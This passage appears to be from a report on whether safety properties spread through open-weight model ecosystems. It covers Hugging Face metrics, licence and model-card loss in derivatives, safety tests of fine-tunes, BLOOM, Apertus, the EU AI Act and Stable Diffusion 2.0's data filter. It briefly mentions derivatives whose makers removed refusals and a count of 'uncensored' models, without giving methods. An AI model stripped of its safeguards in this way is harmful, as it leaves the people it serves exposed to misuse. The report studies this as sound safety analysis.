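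Lambert and Brand put the scores of gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20. The score of gpt-oss-120b was 19 after a week, 10 after two weeks and 20 after 180 days. It is high partly because the other models in its size group have few downloads. After 60 days, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and a score of 13.7. Qwen3.5-4B had almost as many downloads, 6.3 million, but scored only 4.1, because the tenth-placed model in its group of smaller models already had about 1.5 million.

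The metric also counts downloads by people who run a model without modifying it. Few builders can afford to fine-tune a model with 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI initially released only two gpt-oss models, while the Qwen3 family has 66. Lambert and Brand don't list OpenAI among the developers with the main shares of new derivatives.

A safe model could therefore reach many people without becoming a common base model. People who run it unmodified get whatever safety its weights had at release, so it doesn't matter whether that safety would survive modification. But a count of derivatives wouldn't include this benefit, and the model would do little to change what other people build.

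### Hugging Face's influence over defaults

Hugging Face decides how builders find models. The main filters on its model list cover task, size, software library, app, language and licence, but not safety. A builder who wanted a model with filtered training data would have to look through the model cards. The site could add a standard field for safety properties and the tests behind them, like the one it already has for the base model. That would help builders who care about safety, although the experiments on defaults suggest it would have little effect on other builders.

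How models are ranked strongly affects which ones builders see. Only one model appears in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked, according to The AI Wire. Of the 25 most downloaded, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026, while likes tend to go to new frontier models. A safe model of modest ability might not appear near the top of either list, but could do well in a ranking limited to one size and task.

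Coding agents are also starting to use the site. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 68% of agent traffic in April 2026, 6% in May and 44% in July. If builders let an agent pick their base model, the agent's tendency to pick certain models could affect the choice more than the site's rankings. The traffic figures don't show how often builders do this.

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promises that the site will continue to support models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. He also says that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, but he makes no commitment about how the site will rank models. Nvidia has more than 500 of its own models there, so it has an interest in which models builders see first.

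The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The deal was still under review at the end of October, alongside a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia that *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes as years long.

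## What derivatives keep from their parent models on Hugging Face

A safe base model with thousands of derivatives spreads safety only if the derivatives stay safe. Hugging Face's records show how derivatives differ from their parent models in licence, documentation and declared purpose, but not whether they are still safe. Researchers have tested the safety of only a few published derivatives.

### Building a family tree

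Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face when they collected the data. They downloaded each model's metadata, which lists its licence, task, languages and other tags, and used the base-model tags to link parents to children in family trees. The trees leave out some real relationships. For example, two sizes of Qwen 1.5 count as separate families because Alibaba released each as its own base model.

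The family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 spans five generations, with the original model and 146 descendants. The original has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the other 128 descendants all come from Granite through those two.

The shape of this family tree affects how many descendants keep a property. Suppose 16 of Granite's 18 direct derivatives kept a safety property, but the two that others built on lost it. Unless somebody put it back, only 16 of Granite's 146 descendants, or 11%, would have it. A developer who wants to measure retention should first test the derivatives that others build on most. It could also publish its own fine-tunes for common tasks, so that later builders start from versions it has checked.

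A property may also be lost over a long chain of fine-tunes. Many model family trees are much broader than they are deep, but some lines run to nearly 40 generations. If each round of fine-tuning had a 10% chance of removing a property, about 59% of lines would still have it after five rounds and only about 12% after twenty.

### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues borrowed their method from genetics and treated metadata as a model's DNA. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one for each common term:

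v[k] = (number of times term k appears in the record) ÷ (share of all records that contain term k)

The division gives rare terms more weight than common ones such as the tag for English. They then compared two models, a and b, by the angle between their lists:

similarity(a, b) = (v_a · v_b) ÷ (|v_a| × |v_b|)

The result is 1 if two records contain the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common. The main analysis covered 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune. These links produce almost 120 million pairs of siblings, so the team compared a sample. Two other similarity measures gave the same broad pattern, as did all three when applied to model cards.

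Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs of models, as expected. But siblings were also more like each other than like their parent, which can happen only if builders tend to make the same changes. If a parent had ten traits and each child changed one at random, each child would share nine traits with the parent, but two siblings would usually share only eight.

Some of these shared changes probably come from the software that builders use. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) compared the configuration files of 317,133 language models and found that derivatives regularly dropped general settings for producing text and gained settings for a particular task or type of compression. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to Hugging Face's forms affect what uploaders report.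 Two models may therefore have similar metadata only because their builders used the same tools.

If builders make the same changes to parent models, the losses are predictable. A developer can look for what most derivatives of existing models lose and try to change the tools that cause the loss.

### Licences lose their restrictions

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of them, or about 48,000. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, with restrictive and commercial licences mostly near the start and more open ones near the end.

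Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms, which forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. Builders who change the licence on a Gemma derivative most often choose Apache or MIT, neither of which forbids these uses. Other builders removed their parent model's ban on commercial use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that builders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

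The 15% figure may understate how often restrictions disappear, because over 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive and have few conditions to drop. Ajibode and colleagues looked for licence conflicts along chains of models. More than half of the licence fields were empty, so they trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration and tags. They found conflicts in 34.8% of the patterns using only the declared licences, and in 36.8% after adding the predicted ones. The most common conflict was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use. About a fifth of conflicts involved dropping restrictions written for AI.

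These percentages are shares of distinct patterns (87 of 250 and 154 of 419), and a pattern that occurs once appears to count as much as one that occurs thousands of times. They show that a restriction can be lost in many ways, but they don't mean that a third of derivatives break their parent's licence. The program was also right about only 79% of licences in testing.

Restrictions disappear more often when a model becomes part of an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They classified 35.5% of the links between a model and a project as licence violations. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence, while 92% of those that used a permissively licensed model also had a permissive licence.

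The violation rate depends on how one reads the licences. It falls to 3.2% under a set of compatibility rules used by the European Union, which does not cover AI-specific terms. A program that only downloads a model when it runs may also not count as redistributing it, so the project may not have to repeat the model's terms. But even if fewer projects violate a licence, someone reading one of them would usually find no sign that the model's developer had restricted its use.

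A developer can try to keep derivatives safe by writing conditions on use into the licence, as BLOOM's developers did, but later builders may never see those conditions if a derivative's page lists a different licence. Replacing the licence on the page doesn't necessarily cancel the original duty, but it makes accidental violations more likely, and the original developer has little chance of noticing them.

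### Model cards get shorter

Almost every model with a recorded parent or child has a model card, but on average a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found such phrases only on fine-tunes and adapters, and think they come from the software used to make those models.

The training software writes a basic model card by default, and many builders leave it unchanged. Adding a safety section to the template would therefore put one in more cards than asking each builder to write it, though many builders would probably leave the section blank.

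Model cards for large base models often list many languages, while those for their fine-tunes tend to list one or a few, usually including English. A derivative may still work in the languages its card omits, but a builder searching for a Portuguese model wouldn't find it if Portuguese isn't listed. Similarly, a safety property might survive in a derivative's weights even if its card doesn't mention it.

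Records of training data are especially poor. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in metadata. If a developer releases a model trained on filtered data, a builder who finds a derivative usually can't check whether someone has since trained it on the removed material.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% had some safety information, but the amount depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to downloads. Cards for Meta's and Google's models contained more safety terms than those for Qwen, the family that most builders now start from. The cards also rarely made clear whether a model's way of refusing requests came from its own training or from another model whose outputs its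 developer had used as training data.

### Documentation is not a safety test

Larkdesk could publish its furniture chatbot with the right licence, a link to the base model and a careful copy of the safety section from the base model's card, but the chatbot might still be less safe than its parent because fine-tuning had changed its behaviour. Another builder might upload a nearly identical copy of the parent with an empty card, and that copy would be just as safe as the original.

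A developer's safety tests apply only to the version it tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that nobody has to test a derivative before people use it, and that the gap between the tested model and the one in use can widen with each generation. Learning how published derivatives behave requires downloading and testing them.

### Tests of published derivatives

For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi took a census of 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from four base models of one to two billion parameters each. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298, and a language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the dataset and anything related to safety. It found a description of the task on 1,067 cards, the method on 1,060, the name of the dataset on 362 and safety information on 147, or 5.5% of the whole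 census. Only 65 cards had all four.

The 5.5% isn't directly comparable with the 75% among popular models, because that study only looked for safety terms anywhere in the documentation. A safety note also isn't always reassuring. In Han and Takahashi's list of tested models, a model card counts as having one even if the note is only a statement that the maker removed the model's refusals.

They then tested some derivatives from two of the four families, along with some larger models, on 15 public benchmarks. The benchmarks measured whether a model refused harmful requests, refused to help with cyberattacks, answered harmless requests that it might mistake for harmful ones, and had kept its general knowledge and reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table compares the derivatives' average scores with those of the official chat version of their base model.

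| Derivatives tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from Llama, 1 billion parameters | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| 4 from Qwen, 1.7 billion | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| 4 from Llama, 8 billion | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| 4 from Qwen, 27 billion | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

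Only scores for knowledge and reasoning fell in every group. Han and Takahashi conclude that fine-tuning caused losses but "not a uniform safety collapse". The safety averages also combine very different results. Three of the four small Qwen derivatives lost an average of 5.2 points for refusing harmful requests, while the fourth gained 18.5. The fourth also lost almost 30 points for answering harmless requests, so it had probably become more reluctant to answer anything. If Larkdesk's chatbot changed this way, it would score better on safety but refuse to help more customers who have bedbugs.

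A derivative's purpose was a poor guide to its safety. A coding model made from the small Qwen scored 13.5 points lower than its parent on refusing harmful requests, while another derivative of the same Qwen, trained on harmful data, scored only 2.7 points lower. Among the small Llama derivatives, a model trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, though a builder might well have chosen it for the safety note on its model card.

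However, these results can't provide a retention rate for derivatives in general, because Han and Takahashi chose mostly well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. One of the eight small Llama models is also the model from which Meta made the chat version, rather than a derivative of it. Without that model, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

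The scores are also uncertain. Every model received the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so the tests don't show how the models behave without it. Three language models judged the answers, and in a check of about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22%. One small Llama derivative, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, less than some models built for ordinary tasks. Either the removal had little effect or the tests missed much of its effect. A difference of two or three points between groups therefore means little, though losses of 13 or 14 points are harder to dismiss.

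Deliberately removing refusals is a small part of what builders do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models made for this purpose between January 2024 and early March 2026, equal to about 1% of the 320,065 parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues had counted by 2025. If losses of safety are common among derivatives, most would have to come from people who weren't trying to cause them.

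### What passes down unattended

A property seems most likely to pass down if a derivative won't work without it. Ajibode and colleagues found 68 configuration settings that survived in every model they studied. Software needs the configuration file to rebuild a model before loading its weights, so a builder who deleted it would notice at once. A model still works if a builder deletes a licence condition or a page of safety results. Permissive licences also persist, but they require so little that builders rarely have a reason to replace them.

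Refusals are less predictable. Tests of published derivatives show both large losses and large gains. Quantized copies should be more likely to keep their parent's refusals because nobody has trained them on new data, although compression can still change a model's answers.

The effects of filtered training data may last longer, since a builder would have to supply the missing knowledge, but none of these studies tested this. Controlled fine-tuning experiments would test it better than published derivatives, whose makers seldom recorded the data they used.

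Documentation is easier to preserve, because software can copy it. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could fill in missing metadata when someone uploads a model, and *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that the site display the licences of a model's sources automatically. Hugging Face could also copy safety information from the parent model. But the Llama derivative that lost 14.2 points would then display its parent's better results, so the page would need a note that nobody had repeated the tests on the new version. Running a short safety test on each widely copied derivative would be more useful. In the Granite tree, testing two fine-tunes would cover the starting points for 128 other models.

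## BLOOM and Apertus as examples of documentation and licensing

BLOOM, a 2022 language model, and Apertus, a 2025 Swiss model, both came with detailed documentation of their training data, and their developers hoped that others would learn from how they worked. BLOOM's licence spread quickly for about a year, though mostly through another model. Apertus has a small group of users who value its openness, but its methods have not yet clearly spread to other developers.

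### BLOOM and its licence

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a year-long research project coordinated by Hugging Face with more than a thousand participants. It had 176 billion parameters and was trained on a French public supercomputer. According to the model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), it could write in 46 languages and 13 programming languages, and its developers were volunteers or had an agreement with their employers. BigScience assembled the training text from 498 documented datasets, so outsiders could look up what the model was trained on, which they still can't do for Llama or Qwen.

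BigScience also wrote a new licence, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). The licence applies an idea from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which argued that developers could use licences to forbid harmful uses of AI, and so help to create and enforce norms. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the licence contains 13 restrictions, which the project based on BLOOM's model card and BigScience's ethical charter. For example, nobody may use the model to break the law, to spread verifiably false information that harms people, or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The licence allows other uses, including commercial ones.

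Anyone who publishes a derivative must pass the restrictions on to its users. If Larkdesk published a furniture chatbot made from BLOOM, the chatbot's terms would also have to forbid crime prediction. In practice, many builders on Hugging Face drop their parent model's terms, and BigScience can't see what people do with BLOOM on their own computers. The licence therefore mainly affects people who want to comply with it, such as a company whose lawyers read the terms before a product launch.

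### How the licence spread

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) reports that, among Hugging Face models that declared a licence, the number with a RAIL licence rose from 209 (1%) in September 2022 to 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) in January 2024. By then, only Apache was more common.

BLOOM's own derivatives can explain little of this growth, since only 209 models still had RAIL licences two months after its release. The bigger cause was Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Its developers adapted BLOOM's licence and credited it in their documentation. Thousands of hobbyists then modified Stable Diffusion and had to keep its restrictions. By 2024, image generators were the most common type of model with restrictions on use.

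Stable Diffusion's developers named the licence they had copied, so this case of imitation is well documented. It also resembles the earlier hypothetical in which a dominant developer's small change mattered more than uptake of the safe model. BLOOM has not led in new derivatives at any time since late 2023, but its licence reached tens of thousands of models through the more popular Stable Diffusion.

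Most people who uploaded the 41,700 models probably just kept the licence of the model they started from, so the count overstates how many decided to restrict harmful uses. A better sign of a norm is that several other organisations wrote similar licences themselves. McDuff and colleagues compared seven, including those for Meta's Llama 2, the language model Falcon and the robotics platform GRID. They sorted 77 clauses into 22 types of restriction and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal use. But companies such as OpenAI already had similar rules for their hosted services, so Meta may not have needed to learn from BLOOM.

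McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. The developers wanted to release their work openly but worried about misuse. One explained that writing a licence was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it didn't have. BLOOM's licence spread easily in part because developers could copy it in minutes, whereas adopting a data-filtering method requires training a new model. Four interviews are weak evidence about developers in general, and some of the paper's authors had helped to create these licences. The paper's counts are more reliable, and they show that RAIL ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

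### Restrictions lose ground

Licences with rules on use seem to have become less common among popular models since then. Longpre and colleagues found that models with an acceptable-use policy in their licence, a category that probably includes most RAIL models, fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The sample covered only the most-downloaded models, so RAIL may have remained common among less popular ones.

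Some well-known developers also moved away from restrictive licences. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had written its own restrictive licences and used one for Dolma, a large training dataset. In April 2024 it moved Dolma to an ordinary open-data licence. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a list of forbidden uses much like BLOOM's. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which forbids none of them, and advertised the change as an advantage.

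The licence's restrictions on use were more like a default than a norm. The licence spread with a popular base model and was used less as builders turned to other models. If the restrictions had become a norm, DeepSeek would have expected criticism for dropping them. McDuff and colleagues worried that so many different licences would confuse people, and proposed a tool for assembling a licence from standard clauses. The tool would make restrictions easier to write, but developers competing for builders would still have a reason to leave them out.

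### How Apertus handles training data

The Swiss AI Initiative, which includes the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus in September 2025. In the launch statement, a project leader from EPFL described the model as "a blueprint" for developing trustworthy AI. Swisscom (2025), a partner in the project, announced that both versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team also released its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts needed to rebuild the data, so other developers can copy the method as well as use the weights.

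The most unusual part of the method is that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, retroactively applied website owners' objections to AI companies using their pages. Owners can state these objections in a file called robots.txt. Developers usually check this file only when they collect a page, if at all, so pages collected before the owner objected stay in the data. For *Apertus*, the team took the million largest English-language sites and the million largest in other languages, and looked up each available robots.txt file as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. They kept pages from sites with no robots.txt file, so the method doesn't require owners' permission.

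Apertus's developers also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with markers, and removed the 5% of documents that scored highest for toxicity in each of nine languages. The toxicity filter targeted prejudice, violence and abuse. It wouldn't catch a politely written explanation of how to culture a dangerous virus, so Apertus is safe by construction only in a limited sense.

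To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team changed the training objective. A language model normally learns from every token in a text. Under the Goldfish objective, it reads every token but doesn't learn to predict some of them:

L = −(1 ÷ |G|) × the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens i in G

Here L is the loss, which training reduces, G is the set of tokens counted in the loss, |G| is their number, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct token based on the ones before it. Apertus left roughly 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens out of the loss, or about one in 50. Which tokens are left out depends on the preceding words, so the same ones are skipped each time a passage appears in training. To reproduce 500 tokens, the model would have to predict about ten that it was never trained to predict in that context. If it predicted each of those correctly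 half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They report that the objective suppressed word-for-word recall of even the most repeated passages.

A derivative of Apertus would inherit some of this protection. The removed pages stay out unless a builder adds them back, but the Goldfish objective doesn't protect the builder's own data. If Larkdesk fine-tuned Apertus in the usual way, its chatbot might still memorise customers' addresses from the old conversations.

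Deletion requests are harder to pass on. In its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promises to handle them by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new version every six months. Larkdesk would have to repeat its fine-tuning each time, and derivatives that were no longer maintained would still use the old weights.

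The team also published the values behind Apertus's answers. It wrote a charter of 11 principles and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about them. On average, 97% of those who gave an opinion agreed with each principle, but high agreement is to be expected for principles such as preventing harm and communicating respectfully. During post-training on controversial topics, a Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter, so Apertus learned part of its behaviour from a foreign model even though it was meant to give Switzerland more independence.

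### Performance and users

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models before instruction training. The table gives average scores out of 100 on two groups of tests.

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
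| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The small Apertus was competitive with models of its size. On factual knowledge, however, the large one scored only two points higher than the small one and almost 14 points lower than Qwen2.5, which was already a year old. Respecting opt-outs probably explains little of this gap. In a related study of smaller models, some of the same researchers found that removing the blocked pages caused almost no loss of general knowledge, but some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where major publishers had opted out.

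The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). It can process images and audio, and it can reason before it answers. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus for administrative documents and that reactions from Swiss companies are mixed. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation but still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that take several steps. Liip, a digital agency, thinks version 1.5 is better than the first but too often gives answers that its sources don't support. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

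Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Ibrahim that he knew of more than 100 derivatives and at least 70 outside deployments. He may not know of them all, but builders add more Qwen derivatives than that to Hugging Face in a single day. The large base model is used especially little. The July 2026 copy of its card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, shows 528 downloads in a month. With uptake this low, Apertus could hardly change how common any property is overall, even if all its derivatives kept that property.

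Some builders did choose Apertus for its openness. AI Singapore used it for one version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. EPFL also used Apertus in an open framework for medical models. Documentation can attract builders, but these builders are research institutions, which need it more than a company like Larkdesk does.

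### Other fully open models

Ai2's OLMo models are the closest comparison, since Ai2 also publishes their data, training code and intermediate versions. OLMo 2 32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the large Apertus but scored slightly higher in both groups of tests. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and reported that its base models beat other fully open ones, including Apertus. Olmo 3 is now a better example than Apertus for a developer that wants to prove an open model can compete.

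The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, has stricter rules for data than Apertus. It contains about eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed, so it relies on permission rather than on nobody having objected. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it and found them competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. That was a good result for such restricted data, although Llama 2 was already two years old.

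Hernández-Cano and colleagues used part of the Common Pile, a collection of permissively licensed code, in the last stage of training Apertus. This traceable influence shows that fully open projects help one another, as expected of developers who already share the same aims. Evidence of a wider norm would have to come from companies such as Alibaba or Meta. The Apertus team made such evidence easier to detect by publishing its tools for applying opt-outs, which another developer could reuse and cite.

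### Whether documentation became more common

The most-downloaded models have become less open about their data since BLOOM. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and had trained annotators check their documentation. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1% over the same period, overtaking the disclosed share for the first time.

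The share fell most steeply in the year after BLOOM's release, so popular models clearly didn't follow its example. But the share could have fallen this way even if no developer had become more secretive, because builders changed which kinds of models they downloaded. Up to 2022, most downloads were of small models for classifying or searching text, such as Google's BERT, and their training data was often public. Builders then moved to image generators and chat models, whose developers disclosed less.

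Good documentation may lead more people to use a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had one, but the quality varied widely. Sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were the least likely to be filled in. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads.

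This gives developers a selfish reason to write better cards. But 42 models is a small sample, and a new card contains many things a builder might want, such as instructions for running the model, so the experiment doesn't show that information about safety attracted anyone. A developer who wants people to read its safety tests could put them next to the instructions.

### What EU law requires

Other developers could choose whether to follow the example of BLOOM and Apertus in documenting their models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has made some of the same practices mandatory for new general-purpose models on the European market. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training data, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including machine-readable opt-outs. Developers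 of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Open-weight models with a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, which names the main datasets and the largest websites used. The summary contains far less than BLOOM or Apertus published, and nobody could rebuild a model's training data from it. These duties also don't require developers of exempt models to filter out dangerous knowledge or test how safely the model behaves.

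A builder who modifies a model usually has no such duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a builder counts as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. If the builder can't find out how much computing power the original used, a fixed threshold applies instead.

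The usual estimate of training computing shows how far most fine-tuning falls below this line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves N unchanged, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The small Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is a third of that, or 5 trillion. If Larkdesk's 20,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens and it trains on them three times, it uses 60 million tokens. It would need more than 80,000 times as many to reach the threshold.

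Much larger modifications can also fall below the one-third threshold. To make version 1.5 of the small Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative trained the original on another 4 trillion tokens, about 27% of the original training total. An outside company doing the same would probably have stayed under the threshold, although post-training and longer texts would add to the computing. So the law can require the original developer to document its data, but good documentation of derivatives still depends mostly on builders' habits and Hugging Face's defaults.

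The Swiss AI Initiative has become more careful about the legal claims it makes for its model. In June 2026 its website, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November, the new site, *Open weights, open data, open science*, had replaced this with a description of techniques for respecting opt-outs and preventing memorisation. In the card for version 1.5, the project promises to respect opt-outs "where possible", a qualification missing from the original card. The project gives no reason for these changes on either page, but a developer shouldn't assume that copying Apertus satisfies the law.

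The law also makes Apertus's influence harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues' data ends in August 2025, just as the new duties began, so the Act can't have had much effect on their figures. If more developers now publish summaries of their training data, they may just be obeying the Act. Removing opted-out pages retroactively or training with the Goldfish objective would be a better sign that they had learned from Apertus.

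## Filtered image and video generators after Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Users called this censorship, and the company loosened the filter within two weeks, but most builders stayed with older versions. The filtering was probably only part of the reason, because version 2.0 made other changes too.

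### How the filter worked

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that Stability AI supplied a filter for the generated images, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn it off.

For version 2.0 the company instead filtered the training data, using a score that LAION, the group behind the dataset, had computed for each image. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the group trained a small classifier on images in five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic cartoons) and "sexy". The last three counted as unsafe, so an image could be unsafe without being pornographic. Scores run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), LAION recommended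 a cut-off of 0.5 and reported that the classifier classified 96% of 3,000 hand-labelled images correctly.

Stability AI chose a much stricter cut-off of 0.1, according to the model card on Hugging Face. Strict screening also removes harmless images, which can outnumber the harmful ones removed. An earlier LAION classifier caught 96% of unsafe images but wrongly rejected 8% of safe ones. In a collection of a million images, 30,000 of them unsafe, it would remove about 29,000 unsafe images and 78,000 safe ones. The error rate at 0.1 may have been quite different, but lowering a cut-off can only increase the number of safe images lost.

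Many of the images the filter removed showed people. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, while pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes improved. Larkdesk might have liked the new model for pictures of sofas, but many Stable Diffusion users wanted to make portraits and fantasy characters.

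The filter was also limited because it scored only the images, not their captions. *Into the LAIONs Den* found that some captions in the dataset still contained hateful or targeted language after screening at a threshold of 0.5.

### Child safety and the charge of censorship

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave child safety as the reason for the filter. A model that has learned to depict both children and sexual content can combine the two, even if its training data contained no images of abuse. A company that runs its own image service can block such requests, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Mostaque told users that Stability AI had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw" (sexual and other explicit material).

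*Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), a report from The Verge, describes users' reactions to Stable Diffusion 2.0. One user complained that the company had "nerfed" (weakened) the model. Another called the filter censorship and argued that users of open-source software should make such choices themselves. Others replied that the old versions still worked and that anyone could train the missing material back in. One group planned to raise money for a model without restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

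Mostaque agreed that users could add what they wanted. He compared the model to a pizza base and said it is much easier to add content to a trained model than to remove it. A safe-by-construction baseline could work this way. Most builders would start from a model without the dangerous ability, and only those who wanted it would have to do extra work.

The censorship charge has some merit. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual adult images as to make abusive ones, so a filter can't remove one without the other. But Mostaque said no critic had explained why an open model should contain both sexual images and images of children. The complaint about quality was easier to answer, because a more accurate filter could have kept more of the ordinary pictures of people.

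### What Stability AI changed in version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, saying that it had listened to its users. The company made it by training 2.0 further. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model card, the higher-resolution version was trained for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off of 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with a looser filter, at 0.98. The looser filter was used for the last 8% of the model's roughly 1.9 million total steps. For the lower-resolution version, Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* lists 220,000 steps at 0.98, or about 14% of its total.

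At 0.98 the filter rejected only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI said the filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the new model was better at anatomy, hands and many art styles. The announcement gives no figures for how many images each cut-off removed, so readers can't tell how much sexual material came back along with the ordinary pictures of people.

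Restoring the ability to draw people took a small fraction of the original amount of training, which supports Mostaque's point that adding is easier than removing. It also means that outsiders with enough images and computing power could have done something similar. Microsoft's copy of the model card gives version 2.1's new cut-off near the top, but its training data section still describes the filter as a "conservative" 0.1. A builder who read only that section would think that 2.1 was filtered as strictly as 2.0.

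### The new text encoder

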